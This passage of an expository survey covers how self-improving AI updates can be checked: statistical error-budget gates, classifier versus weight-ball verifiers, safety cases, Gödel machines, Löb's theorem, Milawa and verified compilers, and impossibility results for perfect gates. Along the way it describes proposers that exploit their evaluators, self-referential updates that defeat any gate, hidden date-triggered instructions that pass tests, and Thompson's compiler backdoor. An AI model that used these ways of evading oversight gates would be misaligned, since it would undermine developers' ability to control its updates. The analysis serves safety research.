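A simpler gate that allowed a 5% error in every test also accepted no harmful changes in this experiment, and it used fewer resources. The budget made more difference in simulations where many proposals had no effect, reducing the share of runs with a false acceptance from between 3% and 4% to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of useless changes, not harmful ones, and it also rejected more good updates. When the largest possible gain was 0.10, it accepted 0.32 useful updates per run, compared with 1.30 for the simpler gate.

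The researchers also tried the gate on an image classifier. The first proposal continued training at a lower learning rate, which makes smaller adjustments to the weights. The gate tested it on 25,000 images drawn at random, with repeats allowed. The new version corrected 3,941 of the old version's errors and introduced 954 new ones, so the gate accepted the update. On separate images, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The next proposal had scored 0.43 points higher during development, but in the gate's test it corrected 401 errors and introduced 405, so the gate rejected it. These two decisions show that the procedure can run, but they are too few to show how often it makes mistakes. The revised paper treats the longer training runs as exploratory because the available records do not establish that the accepted changes had passed a valid test.

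The guarantee holds only if the measure stays fixed, the gate chooses each version before drawing fresh tasks for it, and the proposer cannot change the test or the record of spent budget. A certificate for one trained model doesn't cover another run of the same training recipe, which may produce a different model.

Most importantly, the gate certifies only an average score. An update that solves 1% more tasks but causes a disaster once in a million could pass. All five updates in Moser and colleagues' chain of programs would also pass, because the measured score rose each time.

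### Must a fallible gate stop accepting updates?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that one large class of gates faces a harsher trade-off. A classifier gate looks at some features of an update and guesses whether it is safe. Let δ be the chance that it accepts an unsafe update, and let TPR, the true positive rate, be the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens's bound is

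TPR ≤ C·δ^β

Here β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on how much safe and unsafe updates differ in the features the gate uses. The bound assumes that any set of features found in some safe updates also occurs in some unsafe ones. The proof expresses TPR as a sum over the unsafe updates that the gate would accept, giving more weight to those whose features are more common among safe updates. It then uses Hölder's inequality to bound this sum.

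Suppose the gate's decision depends on one number, and its values for safe and unsafe updates follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The bound then holds with C = 2.72 and β = 2/3, so a gate that accepts one in 1,000 unsafe updates can accept at most 2.7% of safe ones.

To keep the total risk finite over an endless run, δ must shrink towards zero, and TPR shrinks with it. If δ follows the 0.05 budget above, the bound for update n is

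2.72 × (0.0304/n²)^(2/3) = 0.265/n^(4/3)

These limits add up to only 0.95, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept, on average, fewer than one of them over an endless run.

Scrivens also calculates a limit for a million updates, with the same two bell curves and the values of δ adding up to 1. If all of the updates were safe, the best classifier would accept about 87. A verifier that could prove half of them safe would accept about 500,000. The figure of 87 depends heavily on how well the gate separates safe updates from unsafe ones. If the bell curves were two standard deviations apart, the same formula would give about 2,950.

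Scrivens notes an exception to the theorem about endless runs. If δ shrinks slowly enough, for example in proportion to 1/(n ln² n), the best classifier may keep accepting updates indefinitely with finite total risk. The main results also assume that the mix of proposals stays the same, which is a strong assumption for a system whose proposer keeps changing. An extension allows some change under stricter conditions.

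### A ball of safe weights

Scrivens's verifier treats the weights as coordinates, so each version of a model is a point and any two versions are some distance apart. It starts from a version known to be safe with a margin m. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the safety measure can change per unit of distance. Every version closer than

r = m/L

is then safe. If the margin is 10 and L is 5, all versions within a distance of 2 are safe, and the gate only has to measure the distance.

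Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable numbers added. "Safe" meant that the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value, so a model that gave fluent instructions for a crime could count as safe. The gate's acceptance rate was 0.352. All 50 versions sampled inside the ball met the condition, but with only 50 samples, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

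The claim of zero false acceptances therefore depends on L, which Scrivens estimated from samples and multiplied by five as a precaution. Dividing the reported margin of 16.31 by the reported L of 0.168 gives an allowed radius of 97, but the experiment capped the radius at 2.53, half the distance from zero to the starting weights. Of 100 versions outside this smaller ball, eight were unsafe, all more than 1.5 times the capped radius from the centre. If any of those eight lay within 97 of the centre, the estimate of L was too low. The test is much stronger evidence for the safety of the small ball than for the method of calculating a safe radius.

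For small networks, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) uses proven values of L, which remove this doubt but shrink the ball. For a controller with 17,408 weights, the radius was 0.00003 with the proven value of L and 0.0238 with the estimated one.

The same paper compares the ball with 18 classifier gates on a controller that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. None of the classifiers kept total risk bounded while continuing to accept updates, and one that was retrained on new data rejected everything after step 42. The ball accepted all 500 of its proposals without an error, but those proposals were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers were tested on. At the classifiers' scale, the ball accepted nothing. The comparison between 87 and 500,000 has the same weakness, because it counts accepted updates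 without considering their size.

The system can move beyond the ball by running a full safety test at the edge and then drawing a new ball around the new version. In tests with a simulated robot arm and obstacles, four of five runs had no false acceptances, but one accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks, which shows that estimated constants can fail in practice.

Scrivens also used this method while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B (7.6 billion parameters). The ball approved 158 of 200 training steps, and the other 42 triggered a full safety test of ten adversarial prompts, which the model passed every time. In another run with a 50-prompt test, the model failed 20 of 49 tests and was unsafe at the end. Scrivens argues that the ball works with any safety test, since it approved a similar share of steps in both runs. But the ball can only extend the safety of its centre to nearby versions of the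 model, and a ten-prompt test is weak evidence of whether the centre is safe.

Both papers are preprints by a single author, so other researchers should repeat the experiments before anyone relies on the numbers.

### Can a gate buy more evidence?

The error-budget gate also accepts or rejects updates based on imperfect evidence, so it seems to be the kind of gate that Scrivens expects to stall. Whether it stalls depends on how much evidence it can collect about each update.

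In Scrivens's million-update example, the gate uses one measurement per update. If it averaged 23 measurements with independent errors, the bell curves would be 4.8 standard deviations apart instead of one. At the same total risk, the gate would then accept about 517,000 safe updates, slightly more than Scrivens's verifier accepts. The bound would still hold, but C would be much larger.

In an endless run, the amount of evidence has to keep growing, though only slowly. A test like the one Wu and colleagues describe could compare an update with a fixed safety threshold instead of with the incumbent. Suppose a safe update scores 0.1 above the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, a test with error share α has at least a 90% chance of accepting it after

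(2/0.1²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln 10)²

trials. With the 0.05 budget, this gives:

| Test number | Share of the budget | Trials needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0304 | about 2,300 |
| 10 | 0.000304 | about 3,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000000304 | about 6,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.04 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10,100 |

The millionth test needs less than five times as many trials as the first. If all one million updates were this safe, the gate would accept at least 900,000 of them on average. The chance of ever accepting an unsafe update would stay below 5%.

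The two results therefore don't conflict. Wu and colleagues also prove a limit similar to Scrivens's. If every test uses at most a fixed number of win-or-lose trials and the error shares have a finite sum, the gate will almost surely accept only finitely many updates. For 512 trials, the maximum number of updates is too large for the limit to matter in practice. In principle, though, a company that gives each new version the same fixed evaluation must eventually let its total risk grow or reject almost everything. It may avoid this choice if it can make the evaluation longer.

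More trials help only if they reveal something new. If an update contains a hidden instruction that activates on a date no test simulates, it will pass 10,000 trials as easily as ten. An attempt to prove the update safe on every date would fail because of that instruction.

The calculation also works only because the safe updates stay 0.1 above the threshold. Wu and colleagues' own gate requires each update to score higher than the last, and on a scale from 0 to 1, a million improvements can average at most one millionth each. Detecting a gain of one millionth would take around 10¹⁴ trials. An endless series of certified improvements on one fixed measure is therefore unrealistic, whatever the error budget.

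Scrivens's contrast between classifiers and verifiers is also less sharp than it appears, because "accept if the weights are within r of the starting point" is itself a yes-or-no rule about an update's features. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule because it assumes that unsafe updates exist wherever safe ones do, which is false within that distance. The verifier's advantage comes from knowing m and L, and a classifier that could use the same knowledge would do just as well.

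### Safety cases for training

None of these gates covers everything that could go wrong while a company develops a model. Safety-critical industries use a broader tool, the safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to both development and deployment, and counts training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, is specifically about training.

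A safety case can contain proofs, but most of it will usually be other kinds of evidence. Suppose a company wants to train the payment agent further and claims that the training run cannot move real money. It might support the claim in four ways:

- An engineer has confirmed that the training computers hold no bank passwords.
- A proof shows that every payment request goes through the gate.
- An accountant has reviewed the spending limit.
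- In practice drills, staff stopped a misbehaving run within five minutes.

A program can check the proof about payment requests. People have to judge the rest, including whether the four points together are enough. For example, the engineer may have overlooked a password, or five minutes may be too long. The conclusion of a valid proof will always follow from its assumptions, but new evidence can weaken a safety case, so someone has to keep it up to date.

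A proof establishes that a program has a stated property. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that this property is the right one, that the proof's assumptions hold on the actual machines, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Because a safety case relies on argument, it can cover claims that nobody can formalise, but a persuasive author can also hide a weak step in it more easily than in a proof.

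A safety case for training is particularly hard to make because the finished model does not yet exist and cannot be tested when the run begins. A model that uses tools during training can also do damage before it reaches any gate for finished versions. The safety case therefore has to rest mainly on what the training environment allows and how quickly people can stop the run.

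## Can a system prove that its successor is safe?

In the update gates described so far, people chose the property and the checker, and the agent could change neither. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, however, can rewrite any of its software, including its goal and the program that searches for proofs, as long as it first proves that the rewrite is worthwhile.

### How the Gödel machine works

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the outside world and can start as any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for useful rewrites of the machine's own code. Usefulness is defined by a utility function u, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

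The proof searcher starts from six groups of axioms, which cover:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- rewards, including the cost of computing and acting
- the environment, meaning which inputs may follow which outputs
- arithmetic, probability and other standard mathematics
- the initial contents of memory, including the code of the proof searcher
- the utility function u

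A program can contain a complete description of itself, just as a program can print its own code.

The searcher tests small programs called proof techniques. They can extend a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording a value read from memory, so no invalid step can get in. The machine rewrites itself when a proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

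u(switch at time t) > u(keep the current program at time t)

The machine checks that t has not yet passed, waits for it, and hands control to the new program.

Keeping the current program also means continuing to search. Suppose one rewrite is worth 70, and never changing anything is worth 60. If the current program would soon find another rewrite worth 90, even after accounting for the delay, keeping the current program is worth 90. The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false, and the machine should wait. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

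This is narrower than "globally optimal" suggests, because the comparison covers only what the existing searcher would find, not every program that could exist. Schmidhuber's theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but they need to be true as well. If the axioms assign an input a value of 3 when its true value is 1, they may still be consistent, but the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber acknowledges that physical hardware makes errors and suggests describing it with probabilities.

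The machine can replace its utility function u too, but only if the new function leads to better results according to the old one. It therefore cannot switch to a fake goal with enormous rewards. This restriction protects whatever goal the designers wrote down, including one that leaves out safety.

### Has one ever rewritten itself?

Finding the first proof could take an extremely long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher assigns lower probabilities to longer proof techniques. In phase i, it runs every technique whose probability p is at least 2⁻ⁱ, giving each one 2ⁱ × p steps. A technique with probability 1/1,024 that needs 1,000 steps will finish in phase 20, when it gets 1,024 steps. By then the searcher may have used about 2.1 million steps. If each extra bit halves the probability, a technique 20 bits longer would take about a million times as long.

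Computer scientists still call such a search asymptotically optimal, because the slowdown for a given technique stays the same no matter how hard the problem is. The machine could also speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof.

Some proofs could be short. To show that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worthwhile, the machine only has to prove that the change saves more time than it takes, without calculating u exactly. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems a practical machine should be given as extra axioms so that it wouldn't have to prove everything from scratch.

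Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber outlined possible implementations of the Gödel machine in 2011, but there seems to be no well-documented case of one completing a non-trivial rewrite by proof. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical approximations. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, describes one such system and found that a coding agent's benchmark score does not reliably show its potential for further self-improvement.

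### Löb's theorem

More computing power would shorten the search, but it would not remove a logical problem that arises when the successor also acts on proofs.

Let T be the theory in which a system reasons, meaning its axioms and rules of inference. Write □P for "T has a proof of P". Anyone who trusts T will accept

□P → P

for every statement P: if T proves it, it is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T itself can rarely prove this:

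If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T can vouch for its proofs of P only when it can already prove P. The theorem holds for any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. Add "not P" to T as an axiom, and call the new theory T*. In T*, □P would lead to P, which contradicts the new axiom. T* therefore proves "not □P", meaning that T has no proof of P.
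3. If T has no proof of P, adding "not P" to it can't cause a contradiction. T* can follow this argument too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T* must be inconsistent.
5. If adding "not P" to T leads to a contradiction, then T proves P.

This limit applies even to simple arithmetic. If T is consistent, it does not prove that 110 ≤ 100, so the sentence "if T proves that 110 ≤ 100, then 110 ≤ 100" is true. But T cannot prove this sentence, because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove that 110 ≤ 100.

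### The Löbian obstacle, line by line

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-improving agents in 2013. They studied tiling agents, which create similar or slightly better versions of themselves that then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles (LessWrong, *tiling agents*). The question is how the first agent can know that the later ones will keep to its goals.

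Suppose the payment agent, here called the parent, reasons in T and is considering a successor that takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. Does(a) means "the successor takes action a", and Safe(a) means "action a is safe".

1. From the successor's code, the parent can prove Does(a) → □Safe(a) for every action a.
2. To approve the successor, it has to prove Does(a) → Safe(a) for every a.
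3. To get from line 1 to line 2, it needs □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every a.
4. If T proves line 3, then by Löb's theorem T proves Safe(a) for every a.
5. One possible action is to pay 30 when the agent has already spent 80 of its budget of 100. T can prove that this is unsafe. By line 4, T also proves that it is safe, so T is inconsistent.

So if T is consistent, the parent can't prove line 3. It has to reject a successor that uses the same standard of proof, even if every action the successor would take is safe.

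The parent could avoid line 3 by predicting each of the successor's actions and proving each one safe. But if it could do that, it would gain little from a successor that is better at choosing actions. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a paper on how an agent can reason reliably about versions of itself that may be much smarter. They call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

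Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win. Similarly, a proof about a successor refers to "every action the successor takes" and never to a particular one. Line 2 has this form, which is why the parent needs line 3.

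The Gödel machine faces a similar difficulty. Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites can't undo the benefits of the first, because the proof of the first has to take all later ones into account. But if the rewritten machine will also act on proofs, the machine may have to prove that its own proofs are reliable. Some rewrites may avoid this problem. If a rewrite only speeds up a routine and keeps the same proof searcher, later rewrites may be much the same with or without it, so the machine can compare the two options without proving that those later rewrites are good. A rewrite that replaces the searcher is harder to justify this way. This doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which applies to rewrites the machine has proved useful and doesn't guarantee how many it can prove.

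### A tower of theories

One way around the obstacle is for the successor to use a weaker theory than its parent. Let T₀ be a theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every statement P. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on.

A parent that reasons in T₃ can prove that the conclusions of T₂ are true, because T₃ includes this as an axiom. It can therefore approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₂. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can't approve another that acts on proofs in T₀.

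A parent that starts at T₁₀₀ allows 100 replacements, but each new version can prove less than the one before. Adding infinite levels above the numbered ones lets the designers leave the number of replacements open at first, but the series must still end because, by definition, any sequence of downward steps through these levels is finite.

### What reflection costs in practice

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a step of this kind in software. They used higher-order logic (HOL), which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as the basis of a popular family of proof assistants. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), they put a formal copy of the logic, "inner HOL", inside the proof assistant HOL4, whose own logic they call "outer HOL". They wanted to infer φ from "inner HOL proves φ".

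An earlier theorem showed that anything inner HOL proves is true in all models of inner HOL. A model is a mathematical structure that gives the symbols a meaning and makes the axioms true. Fallenstein and Kumar construct a model whose numbers, functions and other objects match those outside it. Their program then takes a statement φ and proves that it means the same in the model as in outer HOL. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the model and therefore outside it.

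Outer HOL can't prove that such a model exists without further assumptions, because that would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinity so large that standard set theory can't prove it exists. Set theorists have long studied this assumption, and many consider it harmless, but it is still one more thing a person has to trust.

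Outer HOL needs this assumption to justify trust in inner HOL, and inner HOL cannot reuse it to justify trust in another copy. The researchers therefore extended the method to model polymorphism, which assumes an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals. Roughly, a proof refers to an unspecified level of the hierarchy, and each use of reflection moves one level down. Unlike in the simple tower, every generation can reason in the same way instead of needing its own theory. But the assumptions are stronger, and any particular level still allows only a limited number of steps down.

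### Why unlimited trust would be dangerous

If every version of an agent can trust its successor's proofs, the agent may put off a task forever. Yudkowsky described this problem, known as the procrastination paradox, in 2013. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. On Monday it reasons that its successor on Tuesday will either press the button or first prove that a later version will. Since it trusts the successor's proofs, it concludes that some later version will press the button, and it does nothing. The successor reasons the same way on Tuesday, as does every version after it, so none of them ever presses the button.

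Each version relies on the next version's conclusion, which itself depends on relying on the version after that. If there were a deadline, the last version before it would have to press the button, and the earlier versions could correctly predict this. The Löbian obstacle can therefore block bad reasoning as well as good successors, so anyone who proposes a way to remove it has to show that doing so doesn't allow this kind of error.

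Statistical gates avoid Löb's theorem because they do not require a proof that an update is safe, but they carry some risk of error.

### Successors that a system can still approve

The payment agent can still approve the new payment code pay′ despite the obstacle. That code adds the amount to the counter and compares the result with 100. The parent can prove in T that whenever this comparison gives "true", the new total is at most 100. The proof is about what the code computes and doesn't need the assumption that whatever T proves is true.

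Now suppose pay′ searched for a proof in T that the total would be at most 100, and paid only if it found one. If T is consistent, this code would never exceed the budget either, and with enough time to search it would make the same payments. But to prove it safe by the argument above, the parent would have to prove "if T proves that 110 ≤ 100, then 110 ≤ 100", which it cannot do, so the parent can approve one successor this way but not another that behaves identically.

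The difference matters for gates that require a proof with every call. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound. They formalised their results in Lean, whose full logic, if consistent, cannot be used to prove its own soundness. The assumption must be justified in another way, such as by a stronger theory or human inspection of the checker.

A strict limit on the length of proofs would also avoid the obstacle in principle. For any single statement, T can prove "if this has a T-proof of at most 1,000 symbols, then it is true". Either such a proof exists, and T proves the statement, or T can check every text up to that length and confirm that none is a proof. Checking them all would take far too long. Shorter arguments exist, but they get longer as the limit rises.

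### How Milawa replaces its own proof checker

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis developed for his 2009 doctoral thesis, replaces its own proof checker. It starts with a small checker that accepts only very simple steps. Most provers that grow more powerful rely on people to write the new parts correctly. Milawa instead uses reflection. According to *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, the distinguishing feature of reflection is that the existing prover proves that an extension is correct.

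In a simplified example, the old checker has two rules:

- For any statement P, a proof may include "not P or P".
- From "P or Q" and "not P or R", a proof may conclude "Q or R".

To turn "P or Q" into "Q or P", a proof first uses the first rule to write "not P or P". It then applies the second rule with P in place of R, which gives "Q or P". The new checker accepts both old rules and also allows this swap in a single step. The replacement proceeds as follows:

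1. Davis writes the new checker as a program that Milawa's logic can reason about.
2. He gives Milawa a proof that for every x and φ, if the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then there is some y that the old checker would accept as a proof of φ.
3. The proof goes through x one step at a time. Where x uses an old rule, y uses the same rule. Where x swaps the two halves of a statement, y uses the two old steps instead.
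4. The old checker checks this proof.
5. If it accepts the proof, Milawa installs the new checker. If not, the old one remains in place.

A proof that needs 1,000 swaps now uses 1,000 steps for them instead of 2,000. The gain is small, but the new checker can then approve a third checker with larger steps. Davis continued through a series of checkers until a single step could stand for a long piece of automated reasoning.

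Löb's theorem doesn't stop this, because what the old checker has to confirm is

□ₙₑᵥᵥ φ → □ₒₗᵈ φ

that is, "if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, the old one could accept a proof of φ". It doesn't have to confirm that φ is true. If every replacement has this property, then the first checker, given enough time and memory, could have confirmed everything that the hundredth accepts.

The first checker therefore has to be sound, and Milawa can't establish this itself. An unsound checker could accept false theorems and might approve a bad replacement. Magnus Myreen and Davis later used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its core, about 2,000 lines of code, follows this logic. They extended the proof to the machine code that runs it. This greatly reduces the chance of an error in Milawa, but it requires trust in HOL4.

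An agent could replace its gate in the same way. The parent would prove that the successor's gate permits an action only if the original gate, given enough time, would permit it too. This is possible even if both reason in T. The successor could find proofs faster and choose better among the permitted actions, but it could not act on a new assumption that allowed more than the original theory did. For example, if the bank introduced a new way to reverse payments, the successor could not treat such payments as safe until someone outside the loop added an axiom about them.

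### Compilers that improve themselves

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, proposes a larger test in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (2026). A compiler translates programs from a language that people write into one that a computer can run. Many compilers can translate their own source code, and researchers know how to state formally what a correct one does. For a compiler C, the property is:

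for every program p, C(p) behaves in the same way as p

Here C(p) is the translated program. In the simplest version, "behaves in the same way" means that it gives the same output for every input. Let S be the compiler's own source code. The argument for self-improvement is then:

1. People prove that the first compiler, C, has the property.
2. Since the property holds for every program, it holds for S. The translated compiler C(S) therefore behaves in the same way as S.
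3. S describes a correct compiler, so C(S) is a correct compiler too.
4. C(S) can now translate the compiler again, and the same argument applies.

By induction, every later version is correct, even if each runs faster or uses less memory than the last. If someone adds a new optimisation method to S, they have to prove that the new source code is still correct before step 3 can apply.

Only some verified compilers can compile themselves. CompCert, the best known, compiles C but is written in another language, so it can't compile itself. CakeML can, and Chlipala considers it probably the most prominent example of verified self-compilation. He suggests going further, with a compiler that searches through huge numbers of possible translations on many processors at once. Earlier verified compilers have done little searching and made little use of parallel processing.

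The argument avoids the Löbian obstacle because the property is about what the compiler produces. But the searching compiler could run into the obstacle if it accepted any translation for which it found a proof in T that the program's behaviour stays the same. To prove in T that this compiler is correct, its developers would seem to need the principle that if T proves two programs behave the same way, they do. They could avoid this by having the compiler search for proofs in a weaker theory, or by limiting the compiler to a fixed set of changes they had already proved correct.

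### What "the same behaviour" leaves out

Compilers also have a long history of security problems that resemble worries about self-improving AI. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to another program. The compiler also recognises its own source code and adds the code that inserts the backdoor to every new version of itself. Its author can then remove all traces from the source code, and the backdoor will persist in the versions people run. A compiler with the correctness property can't do this, since the backdoor would change the program's behaviour. But the proof has to cover the machine code that runs, because a proof about clean source code gives no protection if an infected compiler translates it.

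Even if the proof covers the machine code and every output is correct, the system can still leak information. A program has many correct translations, and a compiler that serves several customers could choose among them in a way that reveals one customer's code to another. It could also leak information through the time it takes to respond. Chlipala suggests that people define a set of acceptable behaviours, each fixed in advance, and let the system choose one. The choice may still surprise them, but the system must then keep to it. He and his colleagues have used a method of this kind to prove that compilers can avoid introducing timing leaks.

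Chlipala suggests starting with compilers, because they let researchers study self-improvement on real systems with little risk of catastrophe. Better compilers would also be useful in their own right, since they produce the code that runs AI models and would reduce the cost of computing. He considers it an open question whether systems based on deep learning can meet a good definition of alignment, and he suggests considering AI systems designed from the start to be easier to specify and verify.

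Compiler verification is hard to extend to language models. It compares each translation with a source program, but there is no such reference when a model helps to train its successor, and developers usually want the successor to behave differently. They would need a formal definition of which differences are acceptable, and nobody has one for goals such as honesty or good judgment. Even if a verified compiler translated the training code perfectly, the trained model could still learn to deceive its users.

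## Can any gate accept every improvement and reject everything else?

Löb's theorem limits systems that act on proofs, but a broader limit applies to every fully automated gate, whether it uses proofs, tests or another AI model. If the gate always gives an answer and an update can be any program, the gate will sometimes accept an update that isn't an improvement or reject one that is.

Moser and colleagues prove this in the same October 2026 paper that describes their chain of updates that halved a program's true score. The basic point is older. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits a 2012 paper by Wiedermann with observing that no general algorithm can decide whether a change to a program improves it.

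### Agents as programs

Moser and colleagues model an agent as a program. An update replaces program p with program q, and every program has a true score. The gate receives the code of p and q and must answer "accept" or "reject" in finite time. It is sound if it accepts only programs with a higher true score than p, and complete if it accepts all such programs.

The true score can depend on everything a program would ever do, so there may be no way to compute it. The proofs use a simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. Even though this score covers only one task, a program that has run for a year without answering may finish tomorrow or never.

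### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish (the halting problem). Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on a program's behaviour and not on how the program is written. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

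A perfect checker for the payment agent would determine whether any given payment code would ever exceed the budget of 100. For any program x, we can write payment code that first runs x in isolation and then pays 1,000. This code exceeds the budget if x finishes and pays nothing if x runs forever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

Questions about a program's text are different, since a checker can easily tell whether the code contains the word "pay". Rice also noted that special methods will exist for particular functions, and *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) makes a similar point about programs designed for a specific purpose. It adds that improvement is hard to judge even then, because a change usually makes a program better in some areas and worse in others. The simple payment gate avoids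 the problem because it judges one request at a time, not arbitrary code.

### A candidate that does the opposite

For a given incumbent p, being better than p is a property of a program's behaviour, so Rice's theorem already rules out a perfect gate. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their Theorem 1 nearly restates Rice's theorem, but for any given gate, their proof also provides a specific update on which that gate fails.

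Suppose p always outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate q contains a copy of the gate and, like the Gödel machine, a description of itself. It works as follows:

1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

| Gate's answer | Output of q | True score of q | Gate's mistake |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | Accepts a program that is no better than p |
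| Reject | 1 | 1 | Rejects a real improvement |

The gate always accepts or rejects, so it makes one of these two mistakes. A better gate doesn't help, because someone can build a new q from its code. The same trick works for safety. For example, payment code could run the gate on itself, then pay 1,000 if the gate accepts and nothing if it rejects.

The proof depends on the gate always finishing. With this incumbent, a gate that ran q and accepted once q output 1 would accept every improvement and nothing else. But if q ran forever, the gate would never answer, and the improvement loop would be stuck.

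The proof requires only that the score depend solely on a program's behaviour and that at least one program score higher than another, so it also covers success rates and expected rewards.

Real updates are unlikely to contain a copy of the gate, and a gate that fails only on programs nobody would propose may be good enough. But a proposer can learn to predict the gate by querying it, reading its comments or watching which updates it accepts. Moser and colleagues regard q as the formal counterpart of a proposer that exploits its evaluator in this way. They stress that their theorems describe the worst case and don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings.

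### Searching for one good update

A developer may only need to find one improvement whenever the proposer offers any, rather than get a verdict on every candidate. Theorem 2 also rules out a perfect searcher, which would take the code of a proposer that produces an endless list of candidates and return an improvement from the list, or "none" if there isn't one.

Consider a proposer that lists q first and then repeats p forever. This time q runs the searcher on that same list. It outputs 0 if the searcher picks q, and 1 otherwise. The searcher has three options:

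- If it picks q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p.
- If it picks p, it has returned a program that is no better than itself.
- If it answers "none", then q outputs 1, and the searcher has missed an improvement.

This result does not follow directly from Rice's theorem, because the searcher's task is easier than a gate's. The searcher needs to find only one example, and it can read the proposer's code.

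### Random, secret and human gates

Moser and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that no gate that flips coins and always finishes can give the right answer to every proposal with a probability of at least 2/3. Suppose such a gate existed and used ten flips on some proposal. An ordinary program could try all 1,024 possible sequences and accept if the gate accepts in at least half of them. The number of flips can vary, but it is finite for each proposal because the gate always finishes. The program would therefore always be right, which Theorem 1 rules out.

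Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to build, but q still exists, so the gate still can't be right about every program. Secrecy also becomes less effective as the proposer sees more decisions. A gate that remembers earlier proposals has the same limit, because at any given moment it acts like some fixed gate, which has its own q.

The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because they are about computer programs and an update can't contain a copy of the reviewer. They do apply to an AI reviewer, and to a team of AI agents, since one program could simulate the whole team. Moser and colleagues call the exemption for people a design lesson, not a loophole, because their theorems leave open the option of grounding decisions outside the loop. But the exemption doesn't show that people judge updates well, and a tired reviewer can still approve a bad one.

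### What a time limit restores

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a gate can determine whether a program will halt. It could run the program without outside input until the program either finished or returned to an earlier state, which would show that it runs forever. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states, so in practice gates set a time limit.

Theorem 3 shows that limits restore both guarantees for the measured score. Suppose the gate considers 10 proposals, allows 500 steps to generate each one, and runs each program for at most 1,000 steps. It runs the incumbent, then generates and runs the candidates in turn, and returns the first with a higher score. This takes at most

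1,000 + 10 × (500 + 1,000) = 16,000

simulated steps. The gate never returns a candidate that fails to beat the incumbent within the limit. If the proposer generates all ten in time and at least one beats the incumbent, the gate finds one. The limits can also vary with the program, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

The self-referential candidate q now runs out of time, because it has to run the gate before it can answer, and the gate has to simulate q. If q finished in 900 steps, the simulation alone would take at least 900, leaving no steps for the gate's other work or for q to produce an output. The same contradiction arises for any number of steps up to 1,000, so q is still running at step 1,000 and its measured score is 0.

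The gate rejects q, and the rejection is correct by the gate's own measure, the score within the time limit. But if q kept running, q's copy of the gate would eventually reject q too, and q would output 1. The true score of q is therefore 1, and the gate has rejected a real improvement. The guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, so a chain of accepted updates can also lower the true score.

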